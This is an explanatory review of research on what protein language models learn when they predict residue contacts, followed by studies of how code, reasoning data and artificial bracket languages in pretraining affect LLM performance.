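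Contacts can be read from ESMC in the same ways as from its predecessors. Candido, Hayes and colleagues (2026) again fitted a regression to only 20 proteins and tested it on 20,775, according to Yoo's seminar slides on their Biohub preprint, both titled *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. In Thorstenson's tests on the older benchmark, the categorical Jacobian reached 78.7% on the 600-million-parameter ESMC, compared with 74.2% on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. ESMC's training data are more recent, so they may include more relatives of the test proteins.

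ESMFold2 predicts structures from the activations of the largest ESMC. ESMC's weights stay fixed while the structure network trains, so structural labels don't affect what ESMC represents. The structure network uses *diffusion*, starting from random coordinates and removing the noise in steps. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold3 on a range of tests and beats other models at predicting how proteins fit together, including antibodies and their targets.

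It can work from a single sequence, which is about ten times faster, or add an alignment for difficult proteins. Even with a single sequence, it depends indirectly on alignments. A footnote to Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with Rives, notes that the training data include structures predicted by AlphaFold2, which uses alignments.

Biohub also used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures for an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences, and to design new proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the compact designs and 15–29% of the antibody-based designs bound their targets. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the system was probably not copying known binders.

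Biohub calls the release a "world model of protein biology" and takes the working designs as evidence that the language model has learned the rules that govern proteins. The designs are strong evidence that the whole system is useful, but they cannot show how much ESMC learned from sequences alone, because they come from ESMFold2, which was trained on structures as well as sequences. The contact readouts test this more directly, although they cover only one aspect of a protein's structure.

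## What protein models compute when they predict contacts

A network could predict a correct contact map in several ways. It might have learned general principles of folding, which would also work for proteins unlike any in its training data. It might have stored the coevolution statistics of known protein families and apply them to similar sequences. Or it might rely on patterns tied to particular amino acids, without identifying which positions vary together.

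Biohub favours the first account, based on its working protein designs, but experiments on the language models themselves mostly suggest that they use something closer to stored statistics.

### Looking up pairs of fragments

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the categorical Jacobian, began with a known weakness of ESM-2, which predicts structure more accurately for proteins with more relatives in its training data. A model that had learned the physics of folding should not depend on relatives in this way, because the physics is the same for every protein.

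Cells can make several versions of a protein from one gene, and some versions lack part of a folded region. Zhang and colleagues then predicted the structures of 18 such versions with ESMFold, AlphaFold2 and OmegaFold, another system built on a language model. All three generally gave the remaining piece the same shape as in the full protein. For a version of human myoglobin that lacks two helices, ESMFold's prediction differed from the matching part of the real full-length protein by only 0.81 ångströms. The predicted shape exposes a patch of water-repelling residues that the missing helices normally cover, so the real fragment probably unfolds or takes another shape. The predictions are therefore likely to be wrong, but nobody has measured the structures of these versions to confirm it.

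To find out how much of a sequence ESM-2 needs, Zhang and colleagues took two touching segments of 11 residues each and masked everything else. They then revealed more residues, either next to the segments or at random positions, and calculated

recovery = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ²,

where a is the predicted contact probability from the full sequence and b the one from the masked sequence. They counted a contact as recovered above 0.5.

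When the centres of the segments were 15 residues apart, ESM-2 recovered the contacts for half the pairs with about 16 neighbouring residues revealed on each side. For pairs more than 100 residues apart, it needed about 30. Revealing neighbours was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing random residues. This suggests that ESM-2 doesn't have to identify the whole protein first, because scattered residues should then have helped about as much as neighbours.

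Recovery was often abrupt. In one starch-binding protein, the contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and complete with 14. Among the pairs that recovered, 64–82% jumped by more than 0.5 when one more residue was revealed on each side. This looks more like matching a stored pattern than adding up many small physical effects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of *motifs*, short stretches of sequence that recur in different proteins. The model therefore stores information in units smaller than a protein family, and different families can share these units. They do not rule out that ESM-2 also recognises whole folds, since a continuous stretch of sequence may be enough to identify a fold.

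They also estimated the storage this would take. A protein of 256 residues has 32,640 pairs of positions, so full coupling tables for 20,000 families would need 20,000 × 32,640 × 400 = 261 billion numbers. If each position has at most four contacts, only 512 pairs per family matter, and the total falls to about 4 billion. ESM-2's gains taper off around 3 billion parameters, but a network need not use one parameter per coupling, so the match is suggestive at best.

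### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether models predict contacts from coevolution alone. They renamed the amino acids consistently throughout a family of proteins, which preserves the correlations between columns of the alignment. For example, if K becomes W and E becomes G, two columns that often paired K with E now pair W with G exactly as often.

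A Potts model, which estimates couplings between the columns of an alignment, must return the same contacts. Let π be the renaming, and let h and W be the preferences and couplings that best fit the original alignment. Define new values by

h′ᵢ(π(a)) = hᵢ(a) and W′ᵢⱼ(π(a), π(b)) = Wᵢⱼ(a, b).

With these values, each renamed sequence has the same probability as its original had. No other values fit the renamed alignment better, because if any did, reversing the renaming would give a better fit for the original. Renaming only rearranges the rows and columns of each 20 × 20 table of couplings, so the sum of squares used to compute the contact score stays the same.

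The proof assumes that the fitting procedure treats all amino acids alike and that the alignment's gap symbol keeps its name. Batra and Keluskar confirmed the result on 136 renamed alignments, using a closely related method that estimates the couplings directly from the correlations between columns.

For each language model, they measured *overlap*, the share of the original top L/2 predicted contacts that the model still predicts after renaming. Because their proteins are short, they counted only pairs at least 12 positions apart. Some renamings were random, while others swapped letters only within groups of biochemically similar amino acids, such as K with R or D with E. Five amino acids have no partner in this grouping, so these swaps changed at most 15 letters.

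| Method | Random, 2 renamed | Random, 6 renamed | Random, all 20 renamed | Within groups, 15 renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all 20 amino acids are renamed, ESM-2's overlap is at about chance level. ESM-2's own contact predictor, which was trained on known structures, gave almost the same result (0.028 for random renaming and 0.793 for renaming within groups), so the categorical Jacobian does not explain the low overlap. Random renaming also made ESM-2 much less accurate. On the protein ubiquitin, its precision fell from 73.7% to 5.3%, while the Potts model's stayed at 31.6%.

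The number of changed residues does not explain the difference between the two kinds of renaming. In cytochrome c, renaming within groups changed 76 of 104 residues and left an overlap of 0.699, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions left an overlap of 0.013. Batra and Keluskar call this dependence on particular residues *alphabet anchoring*.

The study covers only nine proteins, each with a single folded unit and between 51 and 164 residues long. Random renaming destroyed the contact map in all nine, but renaming within groups preserved it to widely varying degrees. Overlap was 0.675 for ubiquitin and 0.071 for protein G, so the average of 0.655 does not reliably indicate the overlap for any single protein.

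### Are renamed proteins just unfamiliar?

ESM-2 may lose contacts on randomly renamed proteins because they look like nothing in nature, and any network may fail on input so far from its training data. Batra and Keluskar measured this unfamiliarity as the fall in the average log-probability that ESM-2 gives each residue, and found that it correlated with the loss of contacts (rank correlation −0.70).

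They reply that log-probability and overlap do not always fall together. Under random renaming, log-probability stops falling after about six amino acids are renamed, but overlap keeps dropping, from 0.354 to 0.015. Under renaming within groups, log-probability keeps falling while overlap stays above 0.65. Unfamiliarity alone explains 49% of the variation in overlap, and adding the kind of renaming raises this to 62%.

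The reply only partly succeeds. Once ESM-2 is doing little better than guessing, the average log-probability it assigns has little room to fall, but the sequence can still become stranger in ways the average does not reflect. Renaming within groups also preserves the usual pattern of charged and water-repelling residues, so the renamed sequences may be more familiar to the model than their log-probability suggests.

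A more basic difficulty in comparing ESM-2 with a Potts model is that researchers fit the Potts model afresh to the renamed alignment, while ESM-2 keeps the weights it learned from natural proteins. ESM-2's design does not distinguish one amino acid from another before training, so a copy trained from scratch on a consistently renamed database should predict contacts in renamed proteins as well as the original does in natural ones. Batra and Keluskar accept that a retrained model might pass, but they did not train one.

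Both accounts predict the collapse, so the test does less to settle the dispute than the size of the collapse suggests. If ESM-2 finds stored couplings by matching motifs, changing the letters would break the match. If it had learned the physics, its prediction should also change, because swapping water-repelling residues for charged ones would usually stop a real protein from folding into the same shape. The collapse does rule out the idea that these models use covariation regardless of which amino acids are involved.

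MSA Transformer is the most informative case because, like a Potts model, it takes a whole alignment as input, so all the correlations between columns were still available to it after renaming. Its overlap of 0.147 is above chance, so it may use these correlations to some extent, but most of its predictions still depended on residue identity. Together with the unmasking experiments, this result favours the explanation that the models store statistics tied to particular amino acids, with similar amino acids partly interchangeable.

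### Relatives in the training data

If the models rely on stored statistics, they should do worse on proteins without close relatives in the training data. Thorstenson started with 553 proteins whose structures became public from September 2022 onwards, after the release of ESM-2's training sequences. Only 56 of these had no close match in a large sequence database, where a close match was at least 50% identical over at least 80% of the protein's length. Thorstenson then excluded short proteins and set 10 aside to choose attention heads, which left 29 for testing.

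The categorical Jacobian of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 reaches 36.9% precision on these proteins, compared with 73.3% on an older benchmark. Across the two readout methods, precision falls by 30–36 percentage points. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper bound on the effect of overlap with the training data, because the new proteins are also harder. The filter selects proteins with few known relatives, which would also be difficult for a Potts model. The two benchmarks also use different atoms to measure the distance between residues.

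Batra and Keluskar cite the same fall as evidence that the identity of the letters carries information independent of covariation. The fall doesn't establish this, because a model that had stored only the covariation of known families would also do worse on unfamiliar ones.

A precision of 36.9% is far above chance, so the predictions do not depend only on memorized near-copies of the test proteins. However, two proteins can share a fold even when far fewer than 50% of their residues are identical, so the 29 proteins may have distant relatives in the training data. Many of their motifs may also occur in unrelated proteins.

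### More compute, better contacts

Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* (ESMC) reports that the precision of contact prediction rises in a straight line over several orders of magnitude of training compute, with no diminishing returns so far. The larger ESMC models score close to what was projected from the smaller ones. The 600-million-parameter ESMC performs about as well as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and the 6-billion-parameter version clearly outperforms every ESM-2 model.

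The curve uses protein structures released after 1 May 2023, which keeps previously known structures out of the test. However, the sequences of those proteins or their relatives may have entered the databases years earlier. A rising curve could therefore reflect either general knowledge or a larger store of statistics about protein families.

Batra and Keluskar found no such improvement under random renaming. With all 20 amino acids renamed, overlap on four proteins was 0.042 for ESM-2 with 8 million parameters and 0.035 with 3 billion. Overlap under renaming within biochemical groups rose with model size, so larger models seem to treat similar amino acids as more interchangeable. The lack of improvement under random renaming is unsurprising, because natural sequences provide no basis for a model of any size to treat all amino acids as interchangeable.

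### Fewer parameters and different data

*Protein Language Models* (2024), the preprint that introduced AMPLIFY, questions whether scaling is necessary. It argues that larger models help only if sequence databases accurately reflect which proteins work well in nature, and that the databases probably do not, because they heavily over-represent some kinds of protein. *Is Bigger Always Better?*, from Mila, the Quebec institute that developed AMPLIFY with the drug company Amgen, reports that the 350-million-parameter version beats the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 on some tasks. The smaller model took 17 times less compute to train.

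AMPLIFY is not especially good at predicting contacts. In *recAMPLIFY*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared how well several models predict contacts in proteins from a recent prediction contest, predict the effects of mutations, and assign proteins to known folds. For mutations, the table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Model | Parameters | Contact precision | Mutation effects | Fold accuracy |
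|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 150 million | 23.9% | 0.388 | 64.5% |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 26.8% | 0.415 | 67.5% |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 28.1% | 0.407 | 72.3% |
| AMPLIFY | 120 million | 12.6% | 0.345 | 56.6% |
| AMPLIFY | 350 million | 14.6% | 0.360 | 56.8% |
| recAMPLIFY | 155 million | 17.9% | 0.348 | 69.6% |

The smallest ESM-2 in the table predicts contacts much better than the larger AMPLIFY. One possible reason is the training data. ESM-2 was trained on sequences sampled evenly from clusters of similar sequences, while AMPLIFY's data kept more near-duplicates, which probably gave rare families less weight.

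recAMPLIFY separates the number of parameters from the amount of computation. It passes each protein through two layers, then four times through the same block of ten layers, and finally through two more. That makes 44 layer applications, compared with 32 in the larger AMPLIFY. With the same amount of training data and less than half the parameters, it does better on contacts and much better on folds, but slightly worse on mutations. At this size, AMPLIFY's contact predictions therefore cannot be limited only by how many statistics its parameters can store.

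### Tasks that size does not help

Pretraining on sequences also helps with tasks other than structure prediction, but these gains often level off early. Li, Amini and colleagues ran 370 experiments for *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (2024), training simple linear models on the activations of protein networks with 38 to 650 million parameters. As controls, they used the raw sequence, untrained networks, and trained networks with shuffled weights.

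The tasks fell into three groups:

- **Local structure.** Predicting whether each residue belongs to a helix, a strand or a loop improved with larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining. No other task improved in all these ways.
- **Five tasks with an early limit.** These included predicting a protein's melting temperature and its location in the cell. Pretraining helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five layers, and longer pretraining brought no consistent improvement.
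- **Two tasks with no gain from pretraining.** Both required predicting the effects of several mutations from data on proteins with only one or two. In one, pretrained networks did no better than untrained ones, and in the other they did no better than the raw sequence.

Performance on three of the five tasks in the middle group improved with model size. On two of those three, untrained networks improved by similar proportions, so the gain may have come from having more activations to fit rather than from pretraining. Fine-tuning a whole network usually produced scores above the early limit. Li, Amini and colleagues did not test models above 650 million parameters.

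*Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (Vieira, Handojo and Wilke, 2025) also found that larger models do not necessarily beat smaller ones, in a comparison that included the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that beyond a certain size, models get worse at predicting how well a mutated protein functions.

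Researchers usually score a mutation by the probability the model assigns to the altered sequence. Hou and colleagues found that model size, training data and chance can all make this probability a less accurate measure of the protein's real fitness. A sequence may get a high probability because its family is common in the databases, whether or not it functions well, and a larger model can reproduce that bias more closely.

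More training data can still improve protein models. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compared models trained on yearly versions of one sequence database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved overall and had not levelled off, although the data added in some years made them worse.

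## Code in pretraining and general reasoning

The chess and protein models learned latent variables of their own domains, but the claims about program code concern skills outside programming. Developers usually include code in pretraining even when they aren't building a programming model, and Zhao and colleagues put its typical share at 10–30% of the corpus. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *To Code, or Not to Code?* that the share rose from 4.5% in Meta's Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3. Developers include so much code partly because of a widespread belief that it teaches a model to reason about other subjects.

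### The conjecture about GPT-3.5

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Fu, Peng and Khot (December 2022) published a post that tried to trace the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to their sources. According to Petty and colleagues, the three speculated that code was at least partly responsible for the improvement from one series of models to the next, especially in chain-of-thought reasoning (reaching an answer through written steps), sensitivity to information from much earlier in a text, and complex reasoning in general.

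Code might help because predicting it requires a model to track steps and variables more explicitly than ordinary prose usually does. For example, if a program sets `price` to 40, sets `total` to three times `price`, changes `price` to 50 and then prints `total`, a model has to follow the steps in order to predict the output, 120. It also has to keep track of both variables, because `price` changes after `total` is calculated. In a longer program, the line that sets a variable may be hundreds of tokens from the line that uses it, and loops and functions may be nested, so the model also has to track which block it is in.

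The evidence at the time was weak, because OpenAI's models differed in more than their training on code and the company did not disclose the training data. Openly available pairs of models have a similar problem. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with further training on code, so it has had more training overall. Studies of existing models also had mixed results. Petty and colleagues cite one in which training on code improved the tracking of entities in a text and another in which it had no benefit on tasks from cognitive psychology.

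### A small model with code against a larger one without

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared two existing text-only PanGu models, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, with a new 2.6-billion-parameter model they trained on about 100 gigabytes of similar text plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The table shows accuracy, except in the last row, which shows overlap with a reference program.

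| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Law | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

The small model with code beat the larger one on five of the six tests, but two of those five are programming tests, and it led by less than 2 percentage points on each of the other three. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, so that test probably had only 22 questions, of which the three models got 8, 10 and 9 right. The larger text-only model did no better than the smaller one on three of the tests. If making a model five times larger barely improves its scores on these tests, beating the larger model doesn't show much.

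The comparison was also uneven. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens, while the text-only models trained on about 26.5 billion, and that it had a different number of attention heads and different optimiser settings. It also used a different vocabulary. Any of these differences could produce gaps of a point or two.

Ma and colleagues also added code during instruction fine-tuning. This raised the small text-only model's scores on logic and law but lowered its scores on science and analogies. They concluded that code helps general reasoning more in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

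### How much code is best

Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models of 470 million parameters on the same amount of data, 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data, and text made up the rest. They then tested language reasoning on 11 benchmarks of non-mathematical tasks, such as answering questions, completing sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another.

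The model with 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% higher on language reasoning than the model without code. This is a relative gain, so an average score of 50 would rise to only 51.7. Performance held up until code reached 75% of the data, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the model without code.

World knowledge, measured with two sets of trivia-style questions, fell from the start as the share of code rose. It was 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower with code alone. Programs contain few facts about the world, so a model trained on them instead of text has fewer chances to learn such facts.

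The gain people usually quote from this work, 8.2% on language reasoning, comes from another experiment, in which a model trained first on equal amounts of code and text, then on a mixture with only 10% code. A model that kept the equal mixture throughout gained 3.2% over text alone, so much of the larger gain comes from moving to mostly text later in training. Starting with code alone gave a slightly larger gain in reasoning, 8.8%, but left the model about 14% below the text-only model on knowledge. The designs ranked in the same order in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

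### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

Petty and colleagues trained models of 374 million parameters, using five random seeds for each mixture. Besides arithmetic, they tested *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In one test, a model translates sentences into logical formulas. A phrase such as "on the mat" describes only the object of a sentence during fine-tuning, but may describe the subject in the test.

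On a version of this task with simplified formulas, the fitted trend for the hardest cases rises by 14.7 percentage points as code goes from 0% to 100% of a fixed budget. The improvement came from working out who did what to whom, not from learning to close brackets, which formulas and programs both use. More code did not, in general, produce more formulas with balanced brackets.

The benefit did not extend to tasks that required ordinary language as output. Models trained on more code were worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at recognising what a speaker implies and at general knowledge. These scores fell even when Petty and colleagues kept all the text and added code, so losing text cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that a smaller proportion of text may itself weaken what the model learns about language.

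They also fitted a trend for each task in BigBench, a large collection of varied tests. For multiple-choice tasks with a fixed budget, code significantly widened the spread of the trends and improved the best quarter of them, but did not significantly change the average. This result therefore does not fully support their conclusion that code helps overall.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on data with 25%, 35% and 45% code and finds similarly mixed effects. Models trained on more code scored lower on physical common sense but higher on some science and social reasoning questions. On several benchmarks, the direction of the effect changed with model size. A single figure for the effect of code on "reasoning" therefore depends heavily on which tests are averaged.

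### Separating programs from explanations

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies counted two different kinds of text as code. Their corpus has seven domains, two of which contain programs:

- **Code** consists of standalone programs, mainly from GitHub, with comments and explanations stripped out. After cleaning, more than 60% of a file must be code.
- **Code-NL** (NL stands for natural language) mixes code with prose. It includes notebooks, question-and-answer pages, and worked problems in mathematics, science or finance that use snippets of code.

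They removed only the first kind. The main model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. On three difficult tests, the model with standalone programs scored lower than the model without them, by 72% on Minerva-Math, 47% on OlympiadBench and 23% on MATH. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, it scored 0.4% higher. The 14.38% drop is the average difference over all the mathematics tests.

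Part of that drop may come from the extra mathematics that replaced the code. If code made up 10–30% of the original data, the model without it trained on 11–43% more mathematics. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower mathematics scores to the smaller budget left for mathematical data.

The appendix also includes results from the same experiment on four other models. In each cell below, the first score is with standalone code and the second is without it.

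| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Reported mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 36.2 / 38.5 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 31.6 / 32.9 |
| Ordinary network, 5B | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 45.1 / 46.6 |
| Ordinary network, 1B | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 20.1 / 25.1 |

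All four models have higher averages and higher MATH-500 scores without code, so the direction of the overall effect is fairly credible. Its size is less certain. With code, the average is 3–6% lower in three of the models and 20% lower in the smallest, but the smallest model's drop is only about 5% over the seven tests that the appendix lists for it.

All four models did better with code on OlympiadBench, the reverse of the main result. This undermines the claim that code hurts performance most on the hardest problems.

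The experiment also cannot show what would happen without any code-like text, because both versions of the corpus contained Code-NL. Zhao and colleagues propose that this mixed material explains the gains in earlier studies. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires a model trained without Code-NL, which they did not train.

Aryabumi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they replaced 15% of a code-only model's training data with GitHub issues, notebooks and programming discussions, language reasoning improved by 6.3%. However, the original training data contained almost no English outside the code, so any readable prose might have helped. Replacing 10% of the code with verified, computer-generated Python problems improved language reasoning by 9%, which suggests that the quality of the code matters too.

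### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the conclusions make it look, because the studies asked different questions.

| Study | What counts as code | What the model without code still reads | Main tests of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Python files | General text | Logic, law, science, analogies |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Source code, with markup in some runs | Text without GitHub or Stack Exchange | Language reasoning |
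| Petty and colleagues | GitHub files, including comments | Filtered web text | Arithmetic, composition, BigBench |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programs without comments | Code mixed with prose, and a dedicated mathematics corpus | Mathematics |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the baseline. Aryabumi and colleagues' model without code scored zero on programming tests. Zhao and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model without "code" still solved 25% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, so it had clearly learned a good deal of programming from the mixed material. Aryabumi and colleagues therefore measured the effect of a model's first exposure to code, while Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of giving more programs to a model that could already program to some extent. The first exposure can easily help even if additional programs hurt.

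The amount of mathematics in the rest of the training data also matters. Petty and colleagues used general web text, which probably contains little worked mathematics, so code may have been one of the better sources of practice with numbers and symbols. In the corpus of Zhao and colleagues, standalone programs competed with a large collection of proofs and worked problems. Code could therefore improve arithmetic in the first study and be associated with lower mathematics scores in the second without contradiction. The tests also differ, since choosing the product of two large numbers from a list takes different skills from solving a competition problem.

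Model size explains less, since both sizes tested by Aryabumi and colleagues show the same trends, and all of Zhao and colleagues' models score lower on average in mathematics when trained with code. But the ordinary networks in these experiments have at most 5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. In most of the studies, models trained on a large share of code do worse on factual knowledge.

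### Which property of code matters

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered code in different ways to find out what makes it useful. They collected 120,000 programming instructions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the answers in ten programming languages. They then made versions of the answers that changed the code's structure, such as by deleting all the spaces and line breaks, or its meaning, such as by replacing variable names with placeholders, replacing keywords with nonsense words or adding absurd comments. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the different versions in 3,331 experiments.

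Almost every change made the code less useful, but damaging its structure did more harm than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming tests. Code with misleading comments remained surprisingly effective. The models seem to benefit from regular patterns in the layout even when the words are unreliable.

However, the way Waheed and colleagues group their changes makes this result harder to interpret. They count rewriting a program as pseudocode or a flowchart as a structural change, yet outside code generation these versions often matched or outperformed the original code. Both keep the order of steps and the branches but drop the exact syntax. Plain numbered steps in English generally did worst. The benefit therefore seems to come from an explicit, visible outline of the procedure, and valid syntax is just one way to provide it.

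The models performed only slightly worse when the comments were replaced with nonsense, and lost more when the program was replaced with prose. This is evidence against the idea that the prose around code is the valuable part. But these models had already been pretrained, usually a stage that includes plenty of code and explanation. Fine-tuning may have taught them to use what they already knew, and the same changes might have different effects in pretraining.

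Even the basic benefit of code in these experiments is modest outside technical subjects. Waheed and colleagues compared an unmodified model with versions fine-tuned on code, on ordinary instructions, and on an equal mixture of the two. Either the code version or the mixture version came first on 64% of the natural-language tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance for two of four models.

The kind of program also matters, but its effects are hard to predict. In *How code helps different tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped Python solutions into ten categories, such as sorting, string parsing and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones). They fine-tuned six models on 1,706 examples from each category and on a balanced mixture. The mixture raised the average question-answering score of all six models by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. It raised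 the average mathematics score of only four, and lowered that of Google's Gemma-2 by 3 points.

No category was best everywhere. On medium-difficulty mathematics, general implementation code raised Llama-3.1's score by 7.6 points, while dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. In the smaller Llama-3.2, implementation code lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by the same amount. These reversals suggest that the effect depends on what a model already knows, but Yu and colleagues did no significance tests, and some of the 660 results would be large by chance. They also compared each fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on something other than code might have improved question answering just as much.

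The code's complexity may also matter. *Not All Code Is Equal* (Yu et al., 2026) found that restricting training code to certain ranges of structural complexity can work better than using a wider range.

### Putting reasoning into pretraining directly

If code helps because it lays out a procedure step by step, other text that does so might help more. Zhao and colleagues tested this with mathematics documents. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to select the documents in their mathematics corpus that looked most like code. These documents have explicit subgoals, indented steps and checks of the result, but contain no programs. Replacing other mathematics text with them, without increasing the overall share of mathematics, raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%. The MATH score rose by 23%, the GSM8K score fell by 6%, and programming scores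 barely changed.

This experiment is better controlled than removing the code, because the amount of mathematics stays the same. But the selected documents are also, on average, more than five times as long as the problems in the MATH collection, and have 4.4 steps instead of 3.4. The gain could therefore come from longer or more advanced mathematics as well as from its layout.

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) went further in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, adding question-and-answer data with worked reasoning to pretraining. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One used only a general corpus, which included some mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the total. The table shows average scores right after pretraining.

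| Reasoning data | Mathematics | Science | Code | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Small, high-quality set | 52.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 76.1 |
| Large, diverse set | 75.6 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 76.5 |
| Both | 72.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality at this stage. Repetition may be part of the reason, because the small set has 1.2 million examples. Each would have to supply about 167,000 tokens to reach 200 billion, so the model must have read each one many times.

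The advantage persisted through later training. After SFT and RL, the model pretrained with both sets averaged 56.7% on difficult tests, compared with 37.9% for the model pretrained with neither. Doubling the latter's fine-tuning data raised its average to 34.0% before RL, still below the 37.3% of the weakest of the other three models. This shows that doubling was not enough, a weaker claim than Akter and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning cannot make up for what pretraining lacked. They did not equalise the total amount of reasoning data, and the other models had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of it.

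*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) tests when to introduce a fixed amount of reasoning data. In a model of 150 million parameters trained on mathematical text, the best share of worked solutions was about 20%. Introducing the same number of solutions later always made the model worse at predicting answers to school word problems. This supports introducing reasoning data early, at least for a very small model and within mathematics.

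Most of the benefit that Akter and colleagues found was also in the subjects of the added data. Their large set is about 56% mathematics and 17% code, and the rest is science and general questions. Mathematics scores improved by 28 points, while the average for common sense, logic and reading comprehension rose by at most 1.2 points in any model.

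## Training on cellular automata, brackets and music before language

Programs share words and subject matter with ordinary text, so part of the effect of training on code could come from shared content. Researchers can exclude that explanation with *pre-pretraining*, a short training phase on artificial or other non-language data before ordinary pretraining on text. The text phase starts from the weights that the first phase produced instead of random ones. Any gain must come from structure that the two kinds of data share, or from weights that are easier to train.

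Earlier experiments tested such transfer in both directions. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues took a transformer trained on text, froze its attention and feedforward layers, and fine-tuned the few remaining parameters on numerical, visual and protein-folding tasks. Pretraining on text could improve results and reduce the computation needed. In the opposite direction, *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020) trained networks on music before language.

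### Brackets that must close

In a nested bracket language, which mathematicians call a Dyck language, every opening bracket must be closed, and the one opened last must close first, as in `([{}])`. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, generated such strings with 64 kinds of bracket, usually opening or closing one with equal probability at each step. After `([{`, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`, so it has a 50% chance of coming next. A network that ignored the earlier symbols would have to spread that 50% over all 64 closing brackets.

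To predict well, the network must track which brackets are open and in what order, even when the matching bracket is hundreds of tokens back. Sentences contain similar links. In "The keys that the guard lost were rusty", the verb "were" must agree with "keys", not the nearer "guard".

Hu and colleagues also used a shuffled version, in which brackets of different kinds may cross, as in `([{])}`. After `([{`, each of the three possible closing brackets has a probability of 1/6. They trained models with 160 million parameters on each source and then on about 665 million tokens of web text.

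| First phase | Final loss on text |
|---|---|
| None | 3.780 |
| Shuffled brackets, 64 kinds | 3.741 |
| Nested brackets, 64 kinds | 3.743 |
| Nested brackets, one kind | 3.760 |
| Other web text | 3.754 |
| Repeated strings, such as `123123` | 3.792 |
| Random integers | 3.798 |

Training on shuffled brackets worked best when it lasted only 500 steps, and much longer training on them made the model worse at language. In a single larger run with 1 billion parameters, the bracket training let the model reach the baseline's final loss with 1.10 billion tokens instead of 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) puts the corresponding reduction in final loss at about 0.6%. Both figures can be right because loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a tiny reduction takes many more tokens.

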